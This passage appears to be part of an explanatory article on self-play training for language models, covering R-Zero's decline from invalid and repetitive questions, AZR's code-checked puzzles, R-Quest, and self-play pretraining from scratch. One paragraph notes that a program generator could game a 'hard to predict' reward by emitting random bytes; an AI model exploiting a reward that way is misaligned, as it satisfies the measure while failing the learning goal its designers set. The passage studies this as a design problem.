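R-Zero's scores rise and then fall. R-Zero writes maths questions in ordinary language and has no program to work out the answers. Its solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer is taken as correct. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6B model peaked after 15 training steps and a 4B model after 45. Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The maths average peaked at 49.1 in round three and fell to 34.6 by round ten, 11.6 points lower than before training.

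Li and colleagues trace part of the decline to invalid questions, which lack a necessary condition or contradict themselves. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, which is supposed to indicate moderate difficulty, but ambiguous questions can also produce partial agreement. After filtering, only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions were valid.

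To test whether invalid questions caused harm, the team trained two copies of the model on 1,273 questions each. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The copy trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 in maths, and the other averaged 46.5, barely above the untrained model's 46.2.

AZR mostly avoids this problem by using code. The computer has already run each program, so every deduction puzzle has a known correct output and every abduction puzzle has at least one known correct input. A wrong majority answer therefore can't become the answer key for either type of puzzle.

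Induction puzzles are less reliable because several programs may fit the examples the solver sees but give different results on the hidden ones. The computer can check that every example is correct, but not that the visible examples and the message contain enough information to identify the intended program.

Repetition is the other problem, and running code does not prevent it. Two programs can pose the same task with different variable names and numbers, and both will run. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from R-Zero's fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5%. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it detects it by comparing wording, which split the most common type into 22 separate groups.

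This may help explain why rewarding programs whose text differed from earlier examples didn't improve AZR. AZR shows the proposer only six past puzzles from a stock that can grow to tens of thousands. *R-Diverse*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a related failure in which self-play returns to old patterns in later rounds because it checks for variety only within the current batch.

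Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, deals with both problems. It first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. A frozen copy of the starting model then compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any poses the same kind of task. If a share p of the other questions pose that kind of task, the new one passes with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. R-Quest reached its best maths average, 51.9, in the tenth and last round.

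It is unclear whether AZR would decline in the same way. *DARC* (2026) describes self-play with code as stable, because running the code gives reliable feedback, and self-play on general questions as often unstable. Yu and colleagues write that AZR also tends to level off quickly, but they chart the plateau for R-Zero, not AZR.

The evidence from AZR itself is mixed. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction puzzles from different points in a training run and found that later puzzles were harder, so the proposer wasn't drifting towards trivial ones. But they also measured a fall in entropy, which could eventually limit what the model learns. Changing the proposer's reward to favour puzzles that the solver gets right half the time, as R-Zero does, lowered final accuracy on the team's validation tests by 2%.

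### Self-play without a pretrained model

All these methods start from a model already trained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Levine and his co-authors instead start both the program generator and the learner with random parameters.

Their reward also differs from AZR's. They first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but a generator could exploit such a rule by adding random bytes, which are hard to predict and teach nothing. They instead reward sequences that would push the learner's parameters along the line of their recent change:

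reward = |g · P(θ_earlier − θ_now)|

Here g is the gradient, which is how the learner's prediction error on the sequence would change with each parameter. The bracket is the difference between the learner's parameters halfway back through training and now, and P rescales each parameter. A sequence the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient, and random bytes should produce one pointing in an unrelated direction. This measure is closer than AZR's success rate to the original aim of rewarding puzzles for how much the model learns from them.

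The generator found programs for recognisable mathematical sequences, including the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Random sampling of 164 million programs found only simple arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7.

The learner's prediction error on text, images, speech, music and DNA fell as computing power increased, following a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, E is the level at which the error would stop falling, and A and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. The rates of improvement were comparable to those from training directly on natural data. Training on randomly chosen programs produced much slower progress. A hand-designed artificial grammar worked better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

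The learner could also pick up simple tasks from examples in its input. After enough examples, it reversed strings with nearly 100% accuracy, and it learned to add numbers.

These abilities are modest. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, under 1% of the size of AZR's main models, and nothing in the results suggests that they could take a coding or maths test. The project also used some natural data, because the researchers chose the training settings using prediction error on web text and DNA. They point out that this kind of self-play can't teach facts about the world. But the experiments do show that a self-made curriculum can teach something useful to a model that starts with no knowledge, which AZR's results can't show.

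### How do AZR's scores compare with newer models?

The NeurIPS abstract by Zhao and colleagues claims "overall SOTA performance" (state of the art) relative to 7B zero-setting models in spring 2025. Newer base models were already catching up in maths. Alibaba released Qwen3 shortly before the AZR preprint appeared, and Li and colleagues later measured 74.2 on MATH500 for Qwen3-4B-Base without further training, compared with the 72.6 that Zhao and colleagues reported for AZR-Coder-7B. AZR-Coder-7B was still far ahead in coding, with 83.5 on HumanEval+ against 54.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

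The leading models, which are much larger, now score far higher. The top score on Vals AI's version of LiveCodeBench is 90.5%, almost 59 points above AZR-Coder-7B's score on the version its developers used. The two versions use different selections of problems, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.
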